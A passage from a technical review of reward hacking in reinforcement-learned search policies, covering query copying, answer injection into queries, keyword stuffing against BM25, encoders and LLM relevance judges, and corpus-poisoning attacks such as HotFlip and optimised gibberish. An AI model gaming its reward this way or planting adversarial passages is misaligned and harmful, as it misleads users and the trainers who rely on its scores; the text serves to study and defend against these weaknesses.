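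Copying the query doesn't meet the definition of exploitation in these experiments. The same Qwen model scored 0.6366 on HotpotQA before any training, so a policy that learned to copy was searching better than the model it started from. The reward and the search quality rose together and then stalled. It is also hard to call copying a loophole, because Jiang and colleagues' prompts for embedding-based search told the model to return the original query if no useful expansion was needed.

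The case for calling it hacking is stronger if the designer also wants to limit token use. The retrained policy used an average of 343 tokens per query on NFCorpus and did no better than the user's own words. But the untrained model had used 911, so training was an improvement even by that standard. Wang and colleagues found a policy that stopped too early. Their best version reached 0.6955 on HotpotQA with 66 tokens per query, so continuing could improve results.

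### Guessed answers

A policy can also write the answer into the query. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection and studied it on three sets of questions, using BM25 to search Wikipedia. The reward was again tiered, ranging from 5.0 when a passage containing an accepted answer appeared in the top five results to −3.5 when none appeared in the top 3,000.

To measure injection, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the policy's queries for accepted answers that couldn't have come from the question. Claude deleted those answers, and the researchers searched again with the cleaned queries.

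| Questions | Queries with an injected answer | Answer in the top result, original queries | Answer in the top result, trained policy | Effect of deleting the injected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% | Results stayed fairly strong |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 48.2% | 58.4% | Results dropped sharply |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | Little change |

(An appendix gives higher rates of 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5% without explaining the difference, but the datasets rank in the same order.) The policy injected most on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions often ask for facts that a language model remembers, and least on SQuAD, whose questions ask about details of particular passages. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy learned when injecting helps.

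Good human searchers also guess. Someone who half remembers that Hans Zimmer composed a film's score will type his name and check it against the results. A correct guess gives BM25 a word that is in the answering passage but not in the question. If the purpose of the search is to find a source for the answer, adding the name makes a good query.

However, people often use search because the model's memory is unreliable. A query that contains a wrong answer tends to retrieve passages about that answer, which the model may take as confirmation. The average success rate can hide this harm. Suppose the original queries succeed on 60% of questions, and the model knows the answer to 70 questions out of 100. Adding its guess to the query raises success to 80% on those 70 but lowers it to 40% on the other 30. Overall success rises to 68%, even though search gets worse on the questions where the model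 needed help.

Jiang and colleagues' measurements can't rule this out. Their detector looked for accepted answers, so it counted only correct guesses. Deleting those guesses shows how much they helped, but nobody measured how many wrong guesses the policy made or how much harm they did. One could find out by asking the model every question without search, then comparing the policy's queries with the users' own on the questions it gets wrong.

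Another weakness of the reward is that a passage counts as a success if it contains an accepted answer, whatever the passage is about. For the TriviaQA question of which Star Trek film was called *The Wrath of Khan*, the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two". A policy that adds "two" to its query could earn the full reward with a passage that has nothing to do with the film. Accepted answers also go out of date. For a Natural Questions item asking for the longest-serving current justice of the US Supreme Court, the accepted answer is Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. Adding his name to the query would earn reward and mislead the user. The reward permits both behaviors, but Jiang and colleagues' results don't show whether the policy learned either as a strategy or did either often.

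Whether knowledge injection was exploitation depends on the aim. It wasn't if the aim is to find passages containing the answers to test questions, because the success rate rose. If the aim is instead to search well for things the model doesn't know, the TriviaQA result provides little evidence either way. Jiang and colleagues warn that injection may be "artificially inflating retrieval performance".

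A remembered fact is safer to add to a query when it doesn't supply the answer. Wang and colleagues told their policy not to insert assumed answers, but their prompt also includes an example that rewrites "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" as a question about Elon Musk. The rewrite adds his name from memory but not his birthplace. Such a substitution can still be wrong. For example, the same prompt advises replacing "the president" with "Barack Obama", which fails if the question is about a different president.

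A policy can also read search results before rewriting a query. In Tu, Su and colleagues' *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025), it sees the top passages from a first search, with a warning that they may contain errors. The passages give it information beyond what it learned in training, but irrelevant ones can also mislead it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a policy was asked what would happen if the dollar stopped being the world's reserve currency. It first wrote a long imagined article, which scored zero. After seeing the results, it wrote a short question about "de-dollarization" and the Chinese yuan, which scored 0.57. By the fourth attempt it had picked up the vocabulary of the company filings that made up the collection, and scored 0.94.

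### A style for each retriever

Writing an imagined document is a more thorough form of knowledge injection. Asked who wrote the song "God's Plan", Yuan and colleagues' policy produced a short encyclopedia entry that named Drake as the writer and gave the album, year and chart position. This suited the retriever, Contriever, which was trained on Wikipedia extracts. For BM25, the policy learned to write keywords instead, turning "who does dwyane wade play for right now" into a few words about his current team. Qwen3-Embedding, trained on large numbers of labelled pairs, worked best with queries that still looked like questions.

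Training improved nDCG with every retriever. The largest gains were 10.8 points for Contriever with a single search (from 45.5 to 56.3) and 11.9 for BM25 (from 45.0 to 56.9). Qwen3-Embedding, which started at 61.5, gained only 2.6.

The policy's search style depended partly on its prompt. For Contriever, the best single-search result came from a prompt that told the model to write an imagined document. When the prompt only described how Contriever had been trained, the policy soon settled on matching keywords and reached 53.2. With BM25, the looser prompt did slightly better than detailed instructions, probably because the model's earlier training data included plenty about BM25. A larger policy, with 14 billion parameters, found a phrasing that the researchers hadn't suggested. It turned "Is it possible to be white and latino?" into "Being white and Latino", which scored 0.965, whereas a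 version phrased as a question scored 0.542.

Training still mattered when the instructions described the style. On BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks that the policy hadn't trained on, Contriever scored 28.84 with the original queries and 34.98 with the policy's. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a similar prompt about Contriever, lowered the score to 27.40. The policy's queries resemble encyclopedia entries, which makes them a poor match for questions. On Quora, where the task is to find questions that mean the same as the query, they lowered the score from 83.36 to 77.27.

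Yuan and colleagues conclude that a policy trained for one retriever generally won't work reliably with another. This is plausible, and Uzan and colleagues saw something similar with their document rewrites, but Yuan and colleagues' evidence is indirect. They compared the successful queries for different retrievers and found similar meanings but very different wording. They measured meaning with embeddings and wording with word counts, so the sizes of the two differences aren't directly comparable. They didn't run one retriever's queries through another, which would have tested the claim directly.

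Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the better rankings helped a separate model answer HotpotQA questions from Contriever's top five documents. The model answered 36.5% correctly with the original queries and 43.7% with the policy's. The answering model played no part in the reward, so this is good evidence that the retrieved documents had become more useful and that the policy wasn't exploiting Contriever. Tu and colleagues try to avoid a narrow query style by choosing BM25 or an embedding model at random to compute each reward, which should favour queries that work with both.

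### Queries and documents trained together

A policy that controls only the query has to adapt to fixed documents. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to add text to both queries and documents. Each training batch contains some queries, documents relevant to them and documents relevant to none of them. The model writes several possible additions for every text. The trainer picks one addition at random for each document, runs the search and computes nDCG, then repeats this with other picks. Each addition's reward is the average nDCG of the searches that used it. Liu and colleagues dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it magnified random differences between these averages.

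On NFCorpus, training the two sides together worked better than training them separately:

| Text added to | nDCG at 10 with BM25 | nDCG at 10 with BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Both, by the untrained model | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| Queries, after training | 38.1 | 37.9 |
| Documents, after training | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Both, after separate training | 38.8 | 37.2 |
| Both, after joint training | 40.3 | 38.4 |

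A model that writes both the queries and the documents could earn this reward with a private convention. For instance, it might add "zebra" to every query and document about radiation. The search would then find the right documents, even though the word has nothing to do with the subject. Publishers who compete for rank can't do this because they don't write the queries.

Joint training brought the vocabularies of the queries and documents closer. Liu and colleagues measured how badly the word frequencies in the documents predict the words in the queries. With BM25, this measure fell from 10.3 for the untrained model to 9.5 after joint training, compared with 10.0 after training on queries alone. A private convention would lower it, but so would a shared set of ordinary words or a smaller vocabulary on both sides.

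In the two examples Liu and colleagues give, the jointly trained model added ordinary words. One search for "carcinogens" should have found a document about polonium-210, a radioactive substance. The separately trained models added related terms that didn't match, such as "genetic mutation" to the query and "radioactivity" to the document. The jointly trained model added "radiation" and "risk" to both. In the other example, it added "Microbiome" to the query "Probiotics" and "Gut Microbiome" to a document about faecal transplants. But two examples picked to illustrate the method can't show that the model never used stranger words.

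The model also worked on other collections. After joint training on NFCorpus, it scored 74.1 with BM25 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where the untrained model had scored 69.6. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that it learned to align queries with documents and didn't just memorise one collection. The result doesn't rule out a private convention, because the same model wrote both the queries and the document expansions on SciFact and could have used the same convention there. A better test would be to search the expanded documents with users' unmodified queries, or with queries from a different model. If the expansions help only when the jointly trained model also writes the query, they depend on something its queries and expansions share. That would be harmless as long as every query passed through the model, but it would matter to anyone who searched the same index without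 it.

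## Keyword stuffing and the scorers it fools

Website owners exploited retrieval scores long before anyone used them to train language models. Their oldest method is keyword stuffing, adding query words to a text to raise its score without making it more useful. Researchers have since tried similar tricks on embedding models and on language models that judge relevance. The results give some idea of what a policy could learn from each kind of scorer.

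### Stuffing and expansion

Adding search terms is often legitimate. Adding "myocardial infarction" to a page about heart attacks helps doctors who search for that term find the page. It is stuffing to add "stroke" to a page with nothing on strokes, because the page then turns up in searches it can't answer. Queries should be judged by their results. The policy in *QueStER* wrote "chicken" twelve times in one query, but its queries found better documents on average, so the repetition was a legitimate form of query expansion.

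Google's current spam policies for web search define keyword stuffing by its purpose: filling a page with keywords or numbers "in an attempt to manipulate rankings". Purpose is hard to establish for a language model, which may write stuffed text only because training reinforced it. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) also refers to intent, but part of its definition can be applied to a model without knowing its intent, namely that spam boosts a page's ranking without improving its true value. This is slightly broader than exploitation, which requires the true objective to fall.

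### How web spam developed

Early search engines ranked pages largely by how often they contained the query's words. *Spam* (2008), a section of a textbook on information retrieval, gives the example of someone searching for "maui golf real estate", who is probably a prospective buyer. Estate agents therefore had reason to repeat the phrase many times on their pages. Repetition annoyed visitors, so some spammers printed the extra words in the same colour as the background, which hid them from visitors but not from the search engine.

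Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe several variants of keyword stuffing. Besides repeating a few words, spammers dumped entire dictionaries onto a page so it would match many queries. They also inserted search terms at random positions in copied articles, partly to get past filters that looked for plain repetition. Search engines responded by screening out repetition, giving little weight to the hidden keyword tags in a page's code, and counting links from other sites, which spammers then began to fake.

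Examples of keyword stuffing in Google's current policies include blocks of text naming cities and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. Sites that violate the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policies also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in Google Search. Google's John Mueller said the company's systems are good at ignoring keyword stuffing, according to the trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2023).

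A reward computed from plain BM25 or a single encoder has none of these defences, so a trick that stopped working on Google years ago may still work on it.

### What repetition earns under BM25

In the older scoring formula that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina discuss, a word's contribution is its share of the page's words multiplied by a weight for rarity. Their example is a 30-word page that contains "apple" six times, a share of 0.2. If the weight is 10, the word contributes 2. A spammer who adds another 30 copies raises the share to 36/60, or 0.6, and the contribution to 6.

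BM25, the subject of Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, limits this gain. A query word that occurs $f$ times in a document contributes

$$\mathrm{IDF}\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L}{L_{\mathrm{avg}}}\right)}$$

IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for words that few documents contain. $L$ is the document's length and $L_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average length in the collection. The constant $b$ sets how much length matters, and $k_1$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With $k_1=1.2$ and no length correction ($b=0$), the fraction becomes $2.2f/(f+1.2)$:

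| Occurrences of the word | Contribution, in units of its IDF | Gain from the last occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| No limit | Below 2.20 | – |

The thirty extra copies of "apple", which tripled the older score, would raise this one by 16%.

Adding a missing query word raises a page's score much more than adding another copy of one it already contains. Suppose someone searches for "goldfish lifespan", both words are equally rare, and a page mentions "goldfish" once but never "lifespan". Nine more copies of "goldfish" add 0.96 to the score, while a single "lifespan" adds 1.00. If "lifespan" is the rarer word, it adds even more.

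The length correction mainly discourages dumping. The training site KodeKloud gives 0.75 as a common default for $b$. At that setting, a word that occurs once in a document a hundred times the average length adds 0.024 times its IDF to the score, compared with 1.00 times its IDF in a document of average length. Dumping can still work for a query with very rare words, because few other pages contain them.

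The limit on repetition applies only to documents. In a query, every copy usually counts in full, so twelve copies of "chicken" and five of "veggie" give "chicken" 2.4 times the weight. Repeating every query word the same number of times doesn't change the ranking, since it multiplies every document's score by the same number. A policy that writes queries can therefore use repetition to emphasise some words over others, and no cap stops it from overemphasising them.

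### Do embeddings cure it?

A bi-encoder doesn't count words and can match a question with an answer that uses different vocabulary, but it can still favour superficial features of a text. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured several of these preferences using pairs of documents that differed in only one respect.

They built the pairs from a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts, such as that Ubisoft published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A template turned each fact into a question about its subject. For each question, the researchers found the one sentence in the article that named both the subject and the answer, then placed this evidence sentence in two different documents:

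| Preference | Document the retrievers favoured | Comparison document |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence followed by other text |
| Early positions | Evidence at the beginning | Evidence at the end |
| Repeated names | Evidence plus two sentences that name the subject | Evidence plus two sentences that don't |
| Literal matches | The same form of the name as in the question | A longer form of the name |

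Both documents in each pair contained the answer, so a retriever that based its scores only on the answer would have scored them about equally. The biases toward short texts, early evidence and literal matches were the strongest. With 250 pairs per test, the results for literal matches imply an average difference of about one standard deviation for Dragon+, one of the better retrievers. The bias is therefore very consistent, but we can't infer from this how many places a document would move in a real search.

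The researchers also tested whether the answer itself mattered by replacing the evidence with a sentence that named the subject but not the answer. Most retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, but the original Contriever, which was trained without questions, tended to score it lower.

One test combined several of the retrievers' preferences. One document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject but not the answer. For the question about the game's publisher, the added sentence was about the game's mixed reviews. The other document contained the evidence for the answer, with the same four sentences about a Nigerian town before and after it. The six bi-encoders scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT, which keeps a separate embedding for every token, and 8.0% for the much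 larger ReasonIR-8B.

The problem is less severe in ordinary searches than these numbers suggest, because an answer rarely sits in the middle of a document about something else. One of the same bi-encoders had a recall at 10 of 0.75 on questions people typed into Google. But the test does show that these models can score a short document that is obviously about the right subject above one that contains the answer.

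Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false answer to the short document, naming Electronic Arts as the publisher. The bi-encoders scored this document higher than the one with the true answer in at least 98.8% of pairs. When GPT-4o models received the false document, they performed 34% worse than with no document. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the document, which probably increased the drop, but many retrieval-augmented systems use similar instructions.

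Classic keyword stuffing also works on encoders. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted queries at the start of random passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, and checked where the altered passages ranked. The two embedding models in this table ranked each altered passage against the entire collection, while MonoT5, a cross-encoder, ranked it among only 100 candidates.

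| Scorer | Ranked first, one copy of the query | Ranked first, three copies | In the top five, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4% | 17.5% | 42.9% |
| E5-base, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 20.4% | 46.8% |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6% | 29.3% | 61.2% |

A single copy of the query rarely fooled the embedding models, but three copies often did. One likely reason is that repetition makes the query a larger share of the text. When a six-word query is added to a 58-word passage, one copy makes up 9% of the words and three copies make up 24%. Fayyaz and colleagues explain the preference for short texts similarly, arguing that unrelated content dilutes the evidence when an encoder compresses a document into one vector.

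Keyword stuffing worked even better when the rest of the text was nonsense. When Tamber and Lin put three copies of the query in front of randomly chosen words instead of a real passage, BGE-base ranked the result first 43.5% of the time. They suggest that the query words have more influence when the rest of the text has no coherent subject. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. BGE-large was slightly harder to fool than BGE-base when the passage was real, but MonoT5-large was easier to fool with nonsense than MonoT5-base.

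### Language models as judges

Trainers who distrust encoders often use a language model instead, which reads the query and the text and rates the text's relevance. In principle, such a judge can tell when a passage mentions the subject but doesn't answer the question.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) compared nine language models' relevance ratings with those of professional assessors, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Several models agreed with the assessors overall about as well as people agree with each other, but the passages that the models wrongly called relevant contained unusually many query words. For GPT-4, these passages contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for passages it correctly rejected.

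To test whether the query words caused the errors, the researchers inserted each of 53 queries into 100 randomly chosen words. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 rated about 14 of the 53 nonsense texts (26%) as perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, and the newer GPT-4o was highly resistant.

Tamber and Lin found that inserted queries and keywords mostly had little effect on their two judges, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This need not contradict the result above, since neither judge was GPT-4 and both studies found that GPT-4o resists stuffed nonsense. The clear exception was Llama 3.1, which rated 22.3% of the texts at least highly relevant when the keywords came after a string of randomly chosen words. Tamber and Lin also tested only random passages and random words. When Alaofi and colleagues inserted query words into passages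 that a search had returned but assessors had rejected, every model made larger errors on average, though most of GPT-4's were small, a score of 1 instead of 0. A policy trained to answer a question will usually write something on the right subject, so the test with passages from real searches is the better guide to how a judge will treat its text.

GPT-4o's ratings were very different when Tamber and Lin inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. With the sentence at the beginning, GPT-4o rated 53.2% of the passages perfectly relevant (3) and 97.9% at least highly relevant (2 or 3). A 2 is reasonable for such a passage, because the rating scale allows it for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". A 3 is harder to defend, because it is meant for passages dedicated to the query. GPT-4o still gave a 3 to 41.4% of the passages when the inserted sentence was hateful,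 compared with 63.1% when it was a harmless sentence of similar length.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the effect of query words from that of meaning. They took passages that both human assessors and the LLM judge had labelled non-relevant and added one of three sentences to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence answered the question without using either "goldfish" or "grow", by saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger. The second used both words but only as an example of word grouping, and the third was the query itself.

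The judges were four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After the query was added, Gemma 3 called most of the passages perfectly relevant, while Mistral and Qwen 3 mostly resisted. Qwen also ignored the sentence about word grouping, but Gemma gave it about as much credit as the real answer. Most judges gave the passages with a real answer a 1 or 2. Yu and colleagues criticise the judges for rarely giving a 3, but by the wording of the scale, a 2 is right when the rest of the passage is irrelevant.

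A judge that resists keyword stuffing in clear cases may still be fooled in borderline ones. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted query phrases into passages from a standard test collection without first removing those the judge found difficult. English phrases raised the rate at which the judge overestimated relevance from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B, though the paper's text also gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%. Translating the phrase into any of seven other languages also raised the rate, to between 25% and 36%.

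Together, these studies suggest that query words change some weak judges' ratings even on clear passages, but affect stronger judges mainly on borderline ones. Because the studies used different passages and prompts, testing this explanation directly would require the same judge to rate clear and borderline passages with and without the query words.

Filtering out inserted text only partly works. Vo and colleagues tried PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious text before the judge receives the passage. The standard version missed most query phrases because they don't look like instructions. A modified version caught nearly all direct copies of the query but missed some rephrased ones. The filter also sometimes deleted legitimate text.

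The judge's confidence doesn't help find its errors either. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen's confidence averaged 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it incorrectly did.

Stuffing may also work with words that aren't in a query, when a text claims to have the quality that the judge is checking for. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) had a 120-billion-parameter model check advertisements for cryptocurrency products against British financial rules. Some non-compliant advertisements contained an added assertion such as "Client can absorb a total loss." On one rule, the judge's accuracy fell from 0.74 on ordinary cases to 0.27 on the altered ones, while on another it was still 0.92. These figures are rough because there were only 28 altered advertisements in total.

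### What a policy could find from reward alone

None of these studies trained a policy on the scores it tested, so we can only infer which features a policy would learn to use. The inference depends on how much each feature raises the score and how often a policy would produce that feature by chance.

I expect a policy that rewrites documents for BM25 to learn to add likely query words, since each new match can raise the score substantially and ordinary rewrites already vary in vocabulary. If the scorer is a bi-encoder, the policy could learn to put the main subject first, use its name instead of a pronoun, and leave out side issues. Each of these changes is common in normal writing and can raise the score without the others, so training can reinforce them separately. Most of them would also help readers, unless the policy cuts something they need. Training slightly shortened Uzan and colleagues'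 rewrites of data-science code, but a preference for short texts is only one possible reason.

Language models often restate a question before answering it, so a policy that can see the query can easily start stuffing. If an encoder gives a higher score for a second and third copy of the question, training could reinforce the repetition. This would be harder for Uzan and colleagues' policy, which never sees the query, though it could guess what people might ask and write several versions. With GPT-4o as the judge, repetition would probably raise the score little, whereas Gemma 3 might reward it from the start. A trainer who picks a small judge to save money should therefore first test it on text with queries inserted.

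A policy whose text already earns a 3 gains nothing by adding an irrelevant sentence that the judge overlooks, so I wouldn't expect training on that judge alone to fill answers with unrelated remarks. But the judge would do little to stop such remarks if another reward favored them, as Chen and colleagues' diversity reward did.

Most of the bi-encoders gave some credit for containing the answer, so a policy that can produce the answer scores higher by including it. A policy that can't may still score well with a short passage that features the right subject prominently. A wrong guess may also lower its score only slightly, since Fayyaz and colleagues' retrievers strongly preferred the short document with the false publisher to the long one with the true publisher. A fairer test of this risk would compare two passages that differ only in the answer.

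Encoders and language-model judges may push a policy in opposite directions on length. Bi-encoders favour short texts, but Yu and colleagues found that summarising a passage lowered the judges' ratings even when another language model had confirmed that the meaning was the same. Expanding a passage raised the ratings of many that had started low, though it could lower those of highly relevant ones. A policy rewarded by an encoder might therefore cut useful detail, while one rewarded by a judge might pad a weak answer. Adding the two rewards could partly cancel these pressures, but how much would depend on the weights and on how much each score varies within a group of samples.

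## Adversarial passages and poisoned collections

People who stuff keywords use tricks they have thought of themselves, but a computer can search for the text an encoder scores highest, which better shows how far the encoder's scores can stray from relevance. Security researchers use this method to study corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds adversarial passages to a collection so that a retriever returns them. Their experiments also bear on the three-premise argument that similarity rewards invite exploitation, because they test whether useless texts outscore useful ones.

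### One passage for many queries

Most later work builds on Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They looked for a single passage that a bi-encoder would return for many different questions. For a group of queries $Q$, the best passage is the one with the highest average similarity:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(a)=\arg\max_a\;\bar q\cdot E(a)$$

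Here $E$ gives a text's embedding and $\bar q$ is the average of the query embeddings. A passage can score well under this formula if its embedding points in the direction of $\bar q$ or is a very long vector.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding vector, so a passage gains nothing from having a longer one. A single passage can then score well on average only if the queries are similar to one another, as with a stock text compared with many references. Zhong and colleagues grouped similar queries and built one passage for each group.

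The search method, called HotFlip, starts from an ordinary passage and replaces its words one at a time. The attacker uses gradients computed from the encoder's weights to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the similarity, then tries the most promising ones and keeps one if the actual similarity rises. The objective doesn't reward grammar, so the passage turns into a jumble of words, though some of them fit the topic. For example, a passage built for basketball questions contained "rookie" and "bulls".

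Zhong and colleagues built their passages from one set of questions and tested them on another. They counted the attack as successful on a question if at least one adversarial passage appeared in the top twenty results. The table shows their success rates on Natural Questions and those from a later reproduction. The collection has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. DPR is Karpukhin and colleagues' bi-encoder, and ANCE is a bi-encoder trained with harder negatives.

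| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, reproduction | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

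With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the unseen questions for every retriever. The passages also worked on other subjects. Fifty passages built for Contriever from Natural Questions reached the top twenty results for 94.1% of finance questions.

The attack did not work on BM25, even when Zhong and colleagues aimed the search at BM25 itself. The search produced passages that repeated a single word, such as "what", and none of them reached the top twenty for any test question. Different questions share few words apart from very common ones, and BM25 gives those little weight.

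Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) confirmed most of the original results in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. However, their success rate for a single passage against the fine-tuned Contriever was 48.4%, compared with 0.5% in the original, which they suspect is a typo. When they tested each set of passages on retrievers other than the one it was built for, success was 0.0% in most cases, so these jumbles of words mostly exploit errors specific to one encoder.

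### Why Contriever does so badly

Li and colleagues found that the attack exploits Contriever's use of dot products to rank passages, since longer vectors can produce higher scores. In one test, the adversarial passages had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, an adversarial passage whose cosine with the query is 0.2 scores about the same as an ordinary passage whose vector points in exactly the same direction as the query's. For the newer retriever Dragon+, the average lengths were much closer, at 70.87 for adversarial passages and 65.65 for ordinary ones, and the attack was far less effective.

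When Zhong and colleagues switched Contriever from dot products to cosines, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.0%, and ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 49.8%. But the search had optimized those passages for the dot product, so a search aimed at cosine similarity might still succeed. The result does mean that a trainer who uses a raw dot product as a reward gives the policy an extra way to earn it. Most of the similarity rewards in the earlier sections used cosines, which don't have this weakness.

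HotFlip is less effective against many newer retrievers too. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests encoders built from large language models.

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that attacks using fifty adversarial passages on Natural Questions had a success rate of 94.8% against a fine-tuned Contriever, 21.2% against BGE-M3, 5.2% against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and 0.0% against GTE. Passages built for one retriever never reached a 1% success rate against another.

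These low rates could mean that the newer encoders contain less error, or that HotFlip is too weak to find it. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) provide evidence for the second explanation in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. They developed a stronger gradient search and ran it on nine retrievers. When the search targeted a single known query, its passage always ranked first out of 8.8 million. An earlier HotFlip attack did this for only 33% of queries with the encoder E5. The stronger search also put a passage in the top ten for every query with three newer encoders, including a small version of Qwen3-Embedding.

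Broader targets were harder to attack. Ten passages aimed at a single concept, such as Harry Potter, reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries about it on six of the nine retrievers. When the target was queries on all subjects, a hundred passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20% of them on most retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif also computed how well the concept attack would do if a passage's embedding could exactly match the average embedding of its group of queries. The real passages achieved most of that success, so the main limit was how little the queries had in common.

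A policy trained on a similarity reward usually has an easier task, because it writes a new text for each prompt and has only one target to match. The limit on the average cosine restricts a policy that gives every prompt the same answer, but not one that writes a different useless text each time.

### Gibberish that beats the right passage

The argument's first premise holds only if useless texts outscore useful ones. Gupta (2026) tested almost exactly this in *NONSENSE*. For each query, a search gradually changed a string of characters, keeping the changes that raised the string's cosine similarity to the query. The search used only the encoder's scores, without gradients, and could not use the query's own words. The finished strings contained almost no dictionary words, and more than half of their characters were punctuation, symbols or spaces.

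Gupta compared each gibberish string's score with the highest score the encoder gave to any passage that people had judged relevant. The gibberish had the higher average score in 32 of the 35 combinations of seven datasets and five encoders. The three exceptions all came from ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument instead of a short question. With E5 on a set of scientific claims, the gibberish averaged 0.902 and the relevant passages 0.836. The typical string ranked first in the collection in 28 of the 35 combinations.

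Random strings outscored the relevant passage for less than 1% of the scientific claims, so the encoders score most nonsense as irrelevant. High-scoring strings are rare, and finding them took thousands of scored attempts per query. They would tell a human reader nothing, but they may carry traces of meaning for the encoder, which processes text as fragments of words. When Gupta allowed only digits and symbols, success on the scientific claims fell from 85–98% to 38–57%.

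These results support the stronger form of the first premise, at least for passages already in a collection. They don't show that gibberish outscores the best useful text someone could write. The search optimised each string for its query, but whoever wrote the relevant passages had never seen the query. A fairer comparison would also optimise a useful passage, with people checking that it stayed useful, and compare the scores. If the useful passage won, a policy that kept raising its score might still end up with good text.

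Scorers that compare the query and passage in more detail did better. ColBERTv2 gave the relevant passages a higher average score on five of the seven datasets. A small cross-encoder scored the relevant passage higher in 94.4% of pairs.

### Attacks that look more like text

A filter can catch most of these passages by their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that is harder to catch this way. It adjusts the embeddings of an existing document's tokens instead of replacing words directly. The adjustment keeps the document's embedding close to the original while making the words differ, and a second model turns the result back into text. The attack needs no queries, because a passage with nearly the same embedding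 as a document should turn up in the same searches.

On one standard set of web queries, the new passages had an average perplexity of 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip. They reached the top ten for fewer queries (43% versus 68%) but the top fifty for slightly more (79% versus 77%). On a collection of short questions, the new passages were hard to distinguish from ordinary texts by perplexity.

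The passages also transferred to other rankers better than HotFlip's did on most datasets. The researchers suggest this is because the passages read more like normal text. Another likely reason is that they kept more of the original document. GPT-4o mini judged that about a quarter of them still expressed the same information as the original, compared with 14% for HotFlip. The attack that transferred best replaced 30% of a document's words at random, which leaves most of the document intact. The measure of success was also lenient, since a passage only had to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant document.

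Training a retriever on adversarial passages can make it more resistant to attack, since ordinary training data include nothing like them. The same researchers made one such passage for each of 7,000 pairs of a query and a relevant document, then fine-tuned the retriever SimLM with these passages as negatives. The attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a rate of 80% would become about 74%. Average nDCG, a measure of ordinary search quality, rose by 0.002. This preliminary experiment leaves open whether more such training would help further or protect against other attacks.

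### What a policy could reach

A gradient search uses the encoder's internals to optimize one text at a time, whether or not the result is readable. A policy receives only scores, starts from fluent text, and learns behavior that it applies to new prompts.

Gupta's search showed that hiding the encoder's internals offers little protection. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for optimising text, also includes an attack that needs no gradients. With ten passages per attack, success rates were 72 to 76% on E5 and on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can use only through an online service.

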